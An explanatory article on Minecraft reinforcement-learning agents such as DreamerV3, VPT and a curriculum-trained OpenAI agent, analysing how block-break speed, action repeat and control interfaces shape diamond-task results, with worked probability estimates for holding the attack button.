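# How Minecraft Agents Respond to Changed Action Timing, Controls and Block Breaking

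## What a Minecraft agent sees, controls and is scored on

Minecraft is a video game set in a world of one-metre blocks. Players dig up blocks, turn the material into tools, and use the tools to dig up harder blocks. Researchers use the game to test artificial agents, partly because each new world has a different layout and longer tasks require thousands of small actions in a workable order. The best-known task is to start with nothing and obtain a diamond. The MineRL competitions of 2019, 2020 and 2021 made this task a common benchmark.

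Groups working on this task gave their agents different versions of the game and different controls. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained the DreamerV3 algorithm in a version where blocks break faster than they do for a human player. At OpenAI, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, gave their agent a human player's mouse and keyboard controls at 20 actions a second. The organisers of the 2020 and 2021 competitions hid the meaning of the actions behind a learned code, though in 2021 they did so in only one of two tracks. These differences raise the question of whether the agents are brittle, meaning that their success depends on such choices. This question can be understood in several ways, and the answer can differ between them.

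### One step of play

An agent's policy is the trained function that decides what it does. It maps what the agent observes to its next action, or to probabilities over actions, from which the agent draws one at random. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, when it achieves something. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In imitation learning, the policy learns from records of someone else's play, which pair each observation with the action the player took. DreamerV3 used only reinforcement learning, while VPT started with imitation learning and then added reinforcement learning.

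Minecraft's clock runs at 20 ticks a second. At each step the environment, which is the software between the agent and the game, supplies an image from the agent's point of view. The policy returns an action, the environment applies it, and the game advances by one tick. The agent then gets the next image, any reward, and a flag for whether the episode is over. In code this is one line inside a loop:

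```
obs, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

An episode is a single attempt. The agent starts in a random place with an empty inventory, and the episode ends when it dies or reaches the step limit. *NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021) set that limit at 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes of game time, and also ended the episode once the agent had its diamond. Hafner and colleagues allowed 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes.

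In the original task, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image and counts of the relevant items in its inventory. Besides the image, DreamerV3 received counts for over 400 items, the highest count of each so far in the episode (so that it could tell which goals it had already met), the item in its hand, and its health, hunger and breath.

### From log to diamond

To break a block, a player points at it and holds down the attack button. According to the Minecraft Wiki, progress resets if the player lets go of the button or points at a different block. An agent lets go of the button if its policy selects something other than attack for even one step.

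The time the button must be held depends on the block and the tool. The base time in seconds is the block's hardness times 1.5 if the player holds something that can harvest the block, and times 5 otherwise. A suitable tool divides that time by 2 if it is wooden, 4 if stone and 6 if iron, and the game rounds the result up to a whole tick. Iron ore has hardness 3, so a stone pickaxe needs 3 × 1.5 / 4 = 1.125 seconds, or 23 ticks. Breaking it by hand takes 15 seconds and yields no ore. A log, usually the first thing a player collects, takes 60 consecutive attack actions by Baker and colleagues' count, with the agent already facing the tree.

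The diamond task rewards the agent for obtaining 12 milestone items. The agent turns logs into planks, and planks into sticks and a crafting table. At the table it can make a wooden pickaxe, which lets it mine cobblestone. It uses cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the furnace smelts into iron ingots. Ingots and sticks make an iron pickaxe, the weakest tool that can collect a diamond. The agent needs several of some items before it can make the next one, but only the first of each earns a reward. Guss and colleagues note that iron is 20 times more common than diamond.

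The competition's reward rises along the chain from 1 for a log to 256 for the iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond, for a total of 1,571. For DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues kept the 12 milestones but gave each a reward of 1, and they added or subtracted 0.01 for each heart of health regained or lost. An episode that reaches every milestone except the diamond earns 547 of 1,571 points (about 35%) on the competition's scale, but 11 of 12 milestone points (about 92%) on DreamerV3's. A reader therefore needs to know which scale a "return" uses to interpret it.

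### What researchers change: timing, controls and rules

The control frequency is how often the policy chooses an action. At 20 times a second, it chooses once per tick. Action repeat lowers that frequency by applying each choice for several ticks. With a repeat of 4, the policy chooses five times a second, and breaking a log takes 15 choices instead of 60. DreamerV3 used a repeat of 4 for Atari games but a repeat of 1, meaning no repetition, for Minecraft.

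A sticky action is one that the environment keeps applying after the policy has stopped choosing it. DreamerV3's jump was sticky because a jump in Minecraft fails if the key is down for only one step. Hafner and colleagues had the environment hold the key down for 200 milliseconds, or four ticks, whatever the policy chose next. Environments can also delay actions unintentionally. According to MineRL's *Environment Handlers* page, a request to equip a tool typically has no effect for two ticks because of a limitation in Malmo, the Microsoft software MineRL is built on.

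The controls differ more, for example between two versions of the MineRL software. In version 0.4, according to MineRL's *General Information* page, an action in the diamond task has eight on-off buttons (attack, jump, sneak, sprint and four directions of movement), two camera angles, and five menus of named options for placing, equipping, crafting by hand, crafting at a table and smelting. This is a factored action space, meaning the policy sets each part separately in the same step, so an agent can run forward, turn and attack at once. Excluding the camera angles, there are 2⁸ × 7 × 8 × 5 × 8 × 3 possible combinations, or about 1.7 million.

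In a flat action space, the policy picks one entry from a list. Hafner and colleagues built one on top of MineRL 0.4.4 for DreamerV3. The policy has far fewer actions to choose from, but an agent can attack and turn in the same step only if the designer has put that combination on the list. MineDojo, another Minecraft environment, takes an intermediate approach. Its *action space* page describes an action with eight parts. Movement and camera are separate, but attacking, crafting, placing and equipping share one part, so an agent can attack while walking but not while crafting.

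MineRL 0.4 also has abstract crafting actions. With a crafting table nearby and the right materials in its inventory, the agent can make a wooden pickaxe by setting one field to "wooden_pickaxe", without opening a menu. Version 1.0 removed these actions. The action list for that version on MineRL's *General Information* page has only buttons and a camera, with no actions for crafting or smelting. To make the same pickaxe, the agent must open the crafting table, move a cursor with the camera action, drag planks and sticks into the correct slots and take out the result, making one cursor movement per tick. This is close to the native interface, meaning the controls a human player uses.

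| | MineRL 0.4 | MineRL 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft version | 1.11.2 | 1.16.5 |
| Image | 64 × 64 pixels | 640 × 360 pixels |
| On-off buttons | 8 | 23 |
| Crafting and smelting | one action each | mouse and menus |
| Choosing what to hold | by the item's name | number keys, or dragging in the inventory |
| Goal of the diamond task | diamond | diamond shovel |
| Competition use | Diamond and BASALT, 2021 | BASALT, 2022 |

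(BASALT is a sister competition with other tasks, such as building a house.) Several rows of the table have little to do with controls. Version 1.0 uses a newer version of the game and a much larger image, and MineRL added a thirteenth reward to the diamond task, worth 2,048 points, for making a shovel from the diamond. According to MineRL's list of changes, the standard observation in 1.0 no longer includes inventory counts, although the diamond task still supplies them. If an agent did worse in 1.0 than in 0.4, that alone wouldn't show whether the menus were the cause.

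The last thing to change is the rules of the game. The most important rule here is the break-speed multiplier, which divides the time a block takes to break. With a multiplier of 10, a log would break in 6 ticks. An action repeat of 10 would also let the policy break the log in six choices, but the log would still take three seconds of the episode. With the multiplier it would take 0.3 seconds, leaving the agent more time to find iron.

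Smaller rules can also affect a score. Hafner and colleagues found that the original environment ended the episode when the agent broke diamond ore. The diamond sometimes goes straight into the inventory, but if it fell to the ground, the episode ended before the agent could pick it up and collect the reward. They removed the rule, and that change alone could raise an agent's diamond rate even if it played no better.

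### Two ways to count success

A paper's headline claim that an agent "obtains diamonds" could refer to the share of episodes in which the agent gets one, or to the share of training runs in which it ever gets one. (A training run is the whole process of training one agent from scratch, over thousands of episodes.) By the end of DreamerV3's budget of 100 million steps, the agent obtained a diamond in 0.4% of episodes, and it had found at least one in all ten training runs.

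The two figures are compatible because each run contains many episodes. If each episode succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* episodes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A hundred million steps hold about 2,780 full-length episodes, and more if the agent often dies early. With *p* at 0.4%, a run would average about 11 diamonds, and the chance of finding none is roughly one in 70,000. This calculation overstates the chance of success, since the rate was lower earlier in training, but even a steady rate of 0.1% would give a run a 94% chance of finding a diamond. The run-level figure is therefore a poor guide to how good an agent is once it can find diamonds, because an agent with a quarter of the success rate could score nearly the same. It does show whether training reliably gets as far as a first diamond, which a pooled episode rate can hide because one lucky run might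 supply all the successes.

In the original competition, Guss and colleagues ranked trained agents by their average milestone reward over 500 episodes, not by either of these numbers. The diamond is worth 1,024 points, so getting one in a single episode out of 500 raises the average by about 2 points, as much as making planks in every episode.

Episode length also affects scores. Baker and colleagues report their most advanced agents' success within 10 minutes of play, while DreamerV3 gets 30 minutes. The longer episode gives an agent more time to find a diamond but also more exposure to hazards such as lava.

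### Sensitive in which sense?

Training sensitivity is how much success changes when an agent is both trained and tested under a different interface. To measure it, a researcher trains a separate agent from scratch under each interface, keeping everything else the same, and tests each agent under the interface it was trained on. Transfer sensitivity is how much a single trained agent's success changes when it is tested under a different interface with no chance to adapt.

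An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. An agent learns to chop trees and gets a log in 90% of episodes. Its designer then reverses the camera's vertical axis, so that the action that used to tilt the view up now tilts it down. A human player could undo this change in the settings menu. A second agent, trained from scratch with the reversed camera, also reaches 90%. The reversed camera is no harder to learn, so the training sensitivity is zero. The designer then puts the first agent into the reversed game without further training. Whenever it looks a little too high, it corrects in the wrong direction and looks higher still, so it spends most episodes looking at the sky. It gets a log in only 2% of episodes, a loss of 88 percentage points by the transfer measure.

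Break speed could produce the opposite pattern. An agent trained from scratch at ordinary speed might never hold attack long enough to get its first log, and so never learn that logs are worth having. A second agent, trained with fast-breaking blocks, might happen to learn to keep attacking until a block breaks, and so perform almost as well when blocks take longer to break. Training sensitivity would then be large and transfer sensitivity small. Experiments would be needed to show whether real agents behave this way.

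Comparing scores from two papers doesn't show how much the interface helped each agent. DreamerV3 and VPT had different controls, but they also had different learning algorithms, episode lengths and block-breaking speeds, and only VPT had learned from human play. Any of these differences could explain a gap between their diamond rates. Some may also offset each other, so two agents with the same score could have had very different amounts of help from the interface.

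## Why holding one button is hard for an agent that samples its actions

DreamerV3's agent draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities. To break a block at ordinary speed, it has to draw attack many times in a row, and a single different draw erases its progress. Hafner and colleagues write that such a policy would almost never manage this while exploring, so they made blocks break faster. They give no figure for "almost never", but we can calculate one from the game's rules and elementary probability.

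### From hardness to ticks

The breaking times given earlier come from adding a fixed amount of progress each tick until the total reaches 1 and the block breaks. For a block the player can harvest, each tick adds *s* / (30*h*), where *h* is the block's hardness and *s* is the tool's speed multiplier (1 for a bare hand). Docs.rs' *azalea_entity/mining.rs*, the source code of an independent Minecraft library, calculates the breaking time in ticks by dividing 1 by the progress per tick and rounding up.

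A log has hardness 2, so breaking it by hand takes 30 × 2 / 1 = 60 ticks. Stone has hardness 1.5 and takes 30 × 1.5 / 2 = 22.5 ticks with a wooden pickaxe, which the game rounds up to 23. Diamond ore has hardness 3 and takes 30 × 3 / 6 = 15 ticks with an iron pickaxe.

The longest hold in the diamond task therefore comes first. The agent has to hold attack for 60 ticks before it has any tools or has received any reward for an item.

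### The wait for an unbroken run

Suppose the agent is facing a tree, and at every step it picks attack with the same probability *p*, whatever it picked before. The chance that its next *n* picks are all attacks is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 60, the chance is about 0.0018, or one attempt in 556. With *p* = 0.99, it is about 0.55.

Most failed attempts end early, so the agent can make many of them in a minute. The more useful number is how many steps it takes on average to complete the first run of *n* attacks. Call this *E*ₙ. The agent first needs a run of *n* − 1, which takes *E*ₙ₋₁ steps on average, and then it takes one more step. With probability *p* that step is another attack and the run is complete. Otherwise the agent has to start again from nothing. This gives

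*E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *p*) *E*ₙ,

or *E*ₙ = (*E*ₙ₋₁ + 1) / *p*. Starting from *E*₀ = 0, the terms add up to 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + … + 1/*p*ⁿ, which equals

*E*ₙ = (*p*⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − *p*).

As a check, getting two heads in a row with a fair coin should take (4 − 1) / 0.5 = 6 tosses on average, which is the textbook answer.

| Block and tool | Ticks | Expected steps, *p* = 0.9 | Expected steps, *p* = 0.99 |
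|---|---|---|---|
| Log, bare hand | 60 | about 5,550 | 83 |
| Stone, wooden pickaxe | 23 | 103 | 26 |
| Iron ore, stone pickaxe | 23 | 103 | 26 |
| Diamond ore, iron pickaxe | 15 | 39 | 16 |

At *p* = 0.9, the first log takes more than four and a half minutes, about 15% of a DreamerV3 episode, even though the agent is standing in front of a tree and attacking on nine steps out of ten. Raising *p* to 0.99 lets the agent get the log 67 times faster but the diamond ore only 2.4 times faster. This is because a run of attacks, once started, lasts 1 / (1 − *p*) steps on average, which is 10 steps at *p* = 0.9 and 100 at *p* = 0.99. Blocks that need far fewer steps than the average run are easy to break, but beyond that length the wait grows exponentially with the number of steps needed.

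If blocks broke ten times faster, the log would need six attacks in a row, and at *p* = 0.9 the wait would fall from 5,550 steps to about 9.

### Before the agent has learned anything

An agent with *p* = 0.9 already strongly prefers attacking. At the start of training, a policy is usually much closer to choosing evenly among its actions. Ecosyste.ms' *Standardized Minecraft Diamond Environment for Reinforcement Learning* lists all 25 of DreamerV3's actions. One is attack and one does nothing. Nine walk, turn or jump, and the other 14 craft, smelt, place or equip something. If the agent picks evenly among them, *p* is 0.04.

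At ordinary speed, the expected wait for a log is then about 8 × 10⁸³ steps. Breaking blocks ten times faster, which nearly solved the problem at *p* = 0.9, still leaves a wait of about 250 million steps. That is two and a half times the length of DreamerV3's training, and the agent would have to face a tree throughout. If one attack is enough to break the block, the wait is 25 steps.

In the first version of their paper, Hafner and colleagues report that they set the break-speed multiplier to 100. This cuts the time to break a log from 60 ticks to 0.6, which the game rounds up to one. The stone and ores in the table also break in a single tick. By this calculation, 100 is more than the agent needs. With a multiplier of 20, a log would take three attacks in a row, and an agent choosing evenly among its actions would break one in about 16,000 steps. With a multiplier of 10, it would probably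 fail to break a log.

The wait matters so much because the agent gets no reward for a half-broken block. DreamerV3 trains its policy on sequences generated by its world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Before the agent has broken a log, the model can't learn that doing so brings a reward, and nothing in the reward favours holding attack.

### How decided DreamerV3's policy can be

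Training can raise *p* in DreamerV3, but not all the way to 1, because the agent draws its actions from a mixture of 99% the network's own probabilities and 1% an even spread over all the actions. Hafner and colleagues added the even spread to keep every action's probability above zero, since a probability of zero would make the logarithms used in training infinite.

With 25 actions, the even part gives each action a probability of at least 0.01 / 25 = 0.0004. If the network assigns all its probability to attack, *p* is 0.99 + 0.0004 = 0.9904. The chance of completing a 60-tick hold is 0.9904⁶⁰, or about 56%. The chance is 80% for stone with a wooden pickaxe and 87% for diamond ore with an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3's training also gives a small bonus for randomness, which may keep *p* a little below this maximum.

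The cap applies to the agent's scores as well as to its exploration, because Hafner and colleagues reported the results of the sampling policy itself. Some researchers let an agent explore by sampling but have it always take its most probable action in the final test, which would make *p* equal to 1 whenever that action was attack.

Still, a 56% success rate is only a small handicap. The expected wait at the cap is 82 steps, so a fully trained agent would need about four seconds per log instead of three. The 1% mixture alone is therefore a weak reason to speed up block breaking. The agent's behaviour before it has learned to hold the button is a much stronger one.

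### Other ways to shorten the run

Faster breaking is one of several possible remedies. The next table gives the expected number of game ticks until the first log under each one. The third column is for an agent that picks attack with probability 0.9 at each choice, and the last is for an agent that picks each option with equal probability.

| Interface | Attack choices needed in a row | Ticks, *p* = 0.9 | Ticks, even choice |
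|---|---|---|---|
| 25 actions, ordinary speed | 60 | 5,550 | 8 × 10⁸³ |
| Blocks break 10 times faster | 6 | 9 | 250 million |
| Blocks break 100 times faster | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Action repeat of 4 | 15 | 154 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Action repeat of 10 | 6 | 88 | 2.5 billion |
| One choice holds attack for 60 ticks | 1 | 60 | 84 |
| Attack as a separate on-off button | 60 | 5,550 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

An action repeat of 4 cuts the wait at *p* = 0.9 from 5,550 ticks to 154, because the agent has fewer opportunities to let go of the button. This assumes *p* stays at 0.9 per choice. If the agent instead let go as often per second as it did without the repeat, its *p* for a four-tick choice would be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the repeat would gain nothing. The first assumption is more realistic for an untrained network, since its probabilities depend on how many actions it has, not on how long each one lasts. But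 a repeat of 4 does little for an agent that chooses evenly, and a repeat long enough to help would also make it walk and turn in large, imprecise steps.

Holding attack automatically avoids this because it doesn't affect the other actions. At OpenAI, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request (*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*). They gave it a "channel attack" action. Choosing it once repeats attack for a set number of steps, with fewer steps for better tools. They also applied a repeat of 4 to the other actions, except for turning the camera and for placing, crafting and equipping items, so the agent could choose a new action every 200 milliseconds, close to a typical human reaction time of 250 milliseconds.

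Hafner and colleagues cite this work as the precedent for their own setting, since both let an agent break blocks in fewer steps. Kanitscheider and colleagues, however, describe repeating the attack and mention no change to how fast blocks break. Their agent makes fewer choices but still spends three seconds on a log, while the DreamerV3 agent spends a twentieth of a second. Kanitscheider and colleagues report that channel attack made mining easier to learn. But they acknowledge that their paper lacks ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, so how much channel attack contributed is unknown.

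A milder version would make attack a sticky action, as jump already is in DreamerV3. If the environment held the attack button down for four ticks each time the agent chose it, the agent would release it only after choosing something else four times in a row. At *p* = 0.9, this would raise the chance of completing a 60-tick hold from 0.18% to about 99.5%, assuming the other choices didn't interfere.

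An agent can lose its progress on a block even while holding the button down, because the game also resets progress when the player points at a different block. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), a method in which a language model designs the rewards for a Minecraft agent, describes an agent that turns 15 degrees per step and can attack up to two metres ahead. If that agent is pointing at the middle of a block face two metres away, one turn moves its aim sideways by 2 × tan 15°, or 54 centimetres. The edge of the block is only 50 centimetres from the middle, so the agent is no longer pointing at it.

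In a factored action space (the last row of the table), the agent can turn or walk without letting go of attack. For an agent choosing at random, attack is now one of two options (pressed or not pressed) instead of one of 25. At ordinary speed, 60 presses in a row would still take about 2 × 10¹⁸ ticks. When blocks break ten times faster, the factored space cuts the wait from 250 million ticks to 126. These figures again ignore the camera. A random turn can still spoil the hold, though fine camera control allows some turns that are too small to matter. A one-degree turn moves the aim by only 3.5 centimetres at two metres.

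According to the Minecraft Wiki, blocks also break five times more slowly while the player's feet are off the ground. An agent that jumps at random while holding attack therefore needs more than 60 ticks to break a log, even if it never releases the button.

Removing actions that can't work also helps. Kanitscheider and colleagues blocked their agent from choosing to craft, equip or place an item when the game wouldn't allow it. A similar rule would leave DreamerV3's agent with 11 of its 25 actions when its inventory is empty. If blocks already broke ten times faster, the rule would cut the expected wait for a log from about 250 million steps to 1.9 million.

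Hafner and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn how long to repeat each action. Such an agent could choose once to hold attack for 60 ticks and still make short, precise turns, but it would first have to discover that long attacks are worthwhile.

### When choices depend on what came before

All these figures assume that each choice is independent of the last, which is wrong for a trained agent. Cracks spread across a block as it breaks, so the agent can see that it has already started. Many agents also have a memory. DreamerV3's network receives its previous action at each step, and the agent that Kanitscheider and colleagues trained used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. An agent could use either the cracks or its memory to learn to keep attacking once it has begun.

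A small change to the calculation shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the chance of starting to attack and *c* the chance of continuing. The expected number of steps to the first run of *n* attacks becomes

*c*⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ / *a* + (*c*⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ − 1) / (1 − *c*).

How often an agent attacks is a poor guide to whether it can break a block. Suppose an agent starts attacking with a probability of only 0.04 at each step but continues with a probability of 0.99. It gets its first log after about 126 steps, or just over six seconds, and over a long stretch it spends 80% of its steps attacking. An agent that attacked just as often, but chose independently at each step, would need about 3.3 million steps, or 45 hours of play, to get its first log.

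Memory and cracks don't help much at the very start of training, however. An untrained network hasn't learned to treat a cracked block differently from an intact one. An agent standing still sees nearly the same image at each step, so its action probabilities stay nearly the same, but it still draws a new action from them each time. The calculation also somewhat overestimates the chance of success at this stage, since it assumes that the agent is already facing a tree and stays there.

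So the figures for even choice describe early exploration reasonably well, while those for a fixed *p* of 0.9 could greatly underestimate a trained agent's ability to hold the button. An agent can also skip the early stage by learning from people, who routinely hold the button down. VPT started this way, so it could learn to continue an attack before it had to discover what attacking was good for.

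## Training runs with faster block breaking

Kanitscheider and colleagues made attacking easier with channel attack, and Hafner and colleagues did so with faster block breaking. Both groups' agents obtained diamonds, but the groups also changed other things, so it is hard to tell how much the easier attack contributed.

### Repeating the attack at ordinary speed

Kanitscheider and colleagues requested items from their agent from a set of 107, ranging from dirt to diamond tools. The agent had five minutes, or 1,500 choices, to get each item and received a reward of 1 if it succeeded. It then got a new request in the same world. An episode lasted up to 30 minutes and ended early if the agent died or failed two requests in a row. Half the time, the agent carried its inventory into the next episode.

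All the agents had channel attack, so the experiment compared only ways of choosing the requests and of rewarding exploration. An item counted as learned if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts.

| Training scheme | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Requests picked evenly, no bonus | 17 |
| Requests picked evenly, bonus for every new item in an episode | 43 |
| Requests picked evenly, bonus only for items not yet learned | about 70 |
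| Requests picked by learning progress, bonus only for items not yet learned | 82 |

In the last scheme, the agent mostly practised the items on which its success rate was changing fastest, including those it was starting to forget. This is a curriculum, a training schedule that adapts to what the agent can currently learn.

Without a bonus or a curriculum, the agent learned to get only things available on the surface, such as dirt, saplings and some wooden tools. It could evidently break logs, but it never learned to mine underground, so making the attack button easy to hold was far from enough for this task. Each figure comes from a single run because one run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, but the variation between runs was low.

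The best agent learned about half of the golden items and a few of the diamond ones, so it obtained diamonds without human data, with blocks apparently breaking at normal speed. Hafner and colleagues therefore claim only that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data *or curricula*.

### What else differed in DreamerV3's environment

The table compares DreamerV3's environment with the original MineRL diamond task.

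| | MineRL diamond task | DreamerV3's version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to break a block | ordinary | ordinary time divided by 100 |
| Actions | buttons, camera and menus, each set separately | one choice from a list of 25 |
| Looking up and down | full range | up to 60 degrees from level |
| Jump | key down only while the policy chooses it | key stays down for 200 milliseconds |
| Breaking diamond ore | ends the episode | doesn't end the episode |
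| Time limit | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Reward for the diamond | 1,024 of 1,571 points | 1 of 12 points |
| Crafting and smelting | one action each | one action each |

Both columns include abstract crafting, which makes the task much easier than it is for a human player. Eight of the 12 milestones are items the agent crafts or smelts, and each has its own action in the list of 25. An agent that picks from the list uniformly at random chooses "craft planks" about once every 25 steps, so it will probably have planks within a few seconds of getting a log. The other four milestones (log, cobblestone, iron ore and diamond) come from breaking blocks, and a randomly acting agent would hardly ever reach them at ordinary breaking speed.

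The list also shows the agent which recipes matter. Hafner and colleagues note that it is specific to the diamond task and leaves out most of the game's 379 recipes. But the list also limits the agent, because it has no sprint action and doesn't let the agent choose to jump and walk forward in the same step. The agent can partly get around the jump limit by choosing jump and then walking forward while the jump key is still held down. The preprint describes no similar hold for attack, and one would help little when blocks break in a single tick.

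Faster block breaking saves a lot of time underground. With an iron pickaxe, stone takes 8 ticks to break at ordinary speed and 1 tick with the multiplier. Digging a tunnel 100 metres long and two blocks high therefore takes 80 seconds at ordinary speed but 10 seconds in DreamerV3's environment, not counting walking time. With bare hands, a block of stone takes 2 ticks instead of 150. Diamonds are rare and deep underground, so an agent that tunnels faster can search more rock before its 30 minutes run out.

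The multiplier is easy to miss. Hafner and colleagues give it as 100 in an appendix to the 2023 preprint. In the 2024 revision, they write only that they follow the setting of Kanitscheider and colleagues, whose paper doesn't describe a multiplier. Danijar Hafner also released the environment online in May 2023 as a proposed standard benchmark, according to Ecosyste.ms. Its description on PyPI, *Minecraft Diamond Env*, covers the actions, observations, rewards and time limit but doesn't mention break speed.

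### From 24 of 40 runs to 10 of 10

For the 2023 preprint, Hafner and colleagues trained 40 agents for 100 million steps each. At least one diamond was found by 24 of the agents, and the most successful agent found diamonds in six episodes. The first diamond came after 29.3 million steps. The project's web page, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, has a video of this diamond being found and gives the time taken as 17 days of play. The median agent needed 74 million steps, or about 42 days of play.

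The 40 agents obtained diamonds in 50 episodes, not counting rare episodes in which an agent found a diamond in a village chest without completing the other milestones. The 40 runs totaled 4 billion steps, or at least 111,000 episodes, so the average success rate over all of training was at most 0.045%. If the 50 successes had been distributed randomly among the runs, we would expect about 29 runs to have at least one. Only 24 did, a hint that some runs learned the task better than others.

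The DreamerV3 figures given earlier come from the 2024 revision by Hafner and colleagues, in which all ten runs found a diamond and agents found one in 0.4% of episodes by the end of training. At that rate, one episode in 250, agents could need up to 125 hours of play per diamond, though less if many episodes end early. The 0.4% isn't directly comparable with the 0.045% above, which is an average over all of training.

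The share of successful runs is easier to compare, and its increase is unlikely to be luck. If the revised algorithm still had a 60% chance of finding a diamond in each run, it would succeed in all ten runs only about 0.6% of the time.

| | 2023 preprint | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a diamond | 24 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Steps per run | 100 million | 100 million |
| Size of the network | 200 million parameters | 200 million parameters |
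| Copies of the game running at once | 16 | 64 |
| Replay ratio | 16 | 32 |
| Computing time per run | 17 days on a V100 GPU | 8.9 days on an A100 GPU |
| Minecraft software | MineRL 0.4.4 | MineRL 0.4.4 |

The replay ratio is the number of remembered steps the algorithm trains on for each new step in the game. Doubling it meant each agent trained on 3.2 billion remembered steps instead of 1.6 billion. Hafner and colleagues found that higher replay ratios helped in Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional survival game, and in a task from DMLab, a set of three-dimensional environments. The larger number of game copies is a less likely cause, since they had found in earlier experiments that it hardly affected performance.

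They also changed the algorithm. The revised version uses a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) and a different design for the part of the network that carries memory from step to step. It puts new experience into each training batch first, then fills the rest with older experience. The critic, the network that estimates future reward, now learns from stored experience as well as from sequences generated by the world model.

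By contrast, the description of the environment hardly changed. Both versions have the same time limit, rewards, 200-millisecond jump and fix for episodes ending early. The 2024 revision doesn't repeat the multiplier of 100, so it may have changed too, but nothing in the text suggests that it did. The better results most likely came from the revised algorithm combined with more training on each step, though no experiment on Minecraft separates the effects of the two.

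*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, again reports ten runs of 100 million steps, with 64 copies of the game and about nine days on one GPU. Every run found a diamond. These details match those from 2024 so closely that this is probably the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

The share of runs that found a diamond rose from 60% to 100% because of changes to the algorithm, in what appears to be the same game with the same controls. The success rate is therefore not a reliable measure of how hard the environment is.

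### Three other algorithms with the same help

Hafner and colleagues also trained three established reinforcement learning algorithms on the task. PPO improves its policy in small steps from recent experience. IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel, and Rainbow learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. Their average returns after 100 million steps are shown below, with each milestone worth 1 point.

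| Algorithm | Average return | Found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | every run |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | no run |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | no run |
| PPO | 5.1 | no run |

Some of the baseline agents reached the iron pickaxe, one milestone short of the diamond, but none found a diamond. Faster block breaking, a short list of actions and abstract crafting therefore weren't enough to find one, at least for these algorithms within 100 million steps. Poor tuning doesn't obviously explain the result, since Hafner and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of randomness for IMPALA and Rainbow specifically on Minecraft, while DreamerV3 ran with its default settings. PPO used one group of settings for all the benchmarks in the paper.

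The comparison favours DreamerV3 in one respect, because it gives each algorithm the same number of steps in the game and DreamerV3 trains more on each step. Hafner and colleagues estimate that PPO runs about ten times faster than DreamerV3 at a replay ratio of 32, unless the game is the bottleneck. With equal computing time, PPO might have played for up to a billion steps, but we don't know whether it would have found a diamond.

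The baselines' scores also suggest that the environment helped a good deal with the earlier milestones. PPO averaged about five milestones, but its policy also samples its actions, so at ordinary speed it would probably have struggled to break its first log. This is an inference from how unlikely a sampled policy is to hold an action for many steps. Measuring how much the environment helped PPO would require training it at ordinary speed as well.

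### Was faster breaking necessary?

The same gap exists for DreamerV3. We have results with fast-breaking blocks for DreamerV3 and other algorithms. To find out whether DreamerV3 needed the faster breaking, we would also want a DreamerV3 run with the same 25 actions, rewards and number of steps, but with blocks that break at ordinary speed. None of the paper's three versions reports such a run in its main text.

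It's hard to see how that run could succeed from an even start, when the first log would take around 10⁸⁴ steps. This shows that the agent needed some help holding the button, but not that the help had to be faster breaking or that the multiplier had to be as high as 100.

Kanitscheider and colleagues provide the best evidence that help other than faster block breaking can work. Their agent learned from its own experience, repeated its attacks instead of breaking blocks faster, and made a few diamond items. But it also had a curriculum, a bonus for new items and sometimes an inherited inventory. DreamerV3 had none of these, so it might have needed the extra time that faster breaking gave it.

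*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes a later Dreamer agent, Dreamer 4, which obtains diamonds using a mouse and keyboard, in sequences of over 20,000 actions. It learned entirely from recorded data, without playing the game during training, so it never had to discover by trial and error that holding the mouse button breaks a block. Its success is therefore only limited evidence about training with faster block breaking.

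Two more sets of runs would answer most of the question. One would use DreamerV3 at ordinary block-breaking speed with no other change. The other would also use ordinary speed, but choosing attack once would hold the button until the block broke. If agents failed in the plain version and succeeded with the hold, the difficulty would be keeping the button down. If they did worse with the hold than with fast-breaking blocks, the likely reason would be the time lost to digging. At 8.9 GPU-days per run, ten runs of each would take about 178 GPU-days. The plain version could take much less GPU time, since a few million steps should be enough to see whether the agents ever break a log.

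These runs would measure training sensitivity. Transfer sensitivity, or how a trained DreamerV3 agent would respond if blocks suddenly took their ordinary time to break, is harder to predict. In training, nearly every block the agent attacked disappeared within a tick or two, so it had no reason to learn to keep attacking. Yet after one tick at ordinary speed, it would still see a block in front of it, which is the situation in which it learned to attack. It might attack again, or its memory of having just attacked might lead it to move on. The main texts report no test of this either.

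### Whether the task was made too easy

Hafner and colleagues justify faster block breaking by saying that it is difficult for an agent to hold down an action for hundreds of steps. They write that removing this obstacle let them focus on "the essential challenges inherent in *Minecraft*". Presumably they mean the difficulties they list elsewhere in the paper: sparse rewards, difficult exploration, long tasks, and worlds that are all different.

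Their figure of hundreds of steps is too high for the diamond task. Breaking stone by hand takes 150 ticks and iron ore 300, but an agent that uses the right tools never has to hold the button for more than 60 ticks. The argument still holds, because even 60 steps is far too long for an untrained agent to hold the button.

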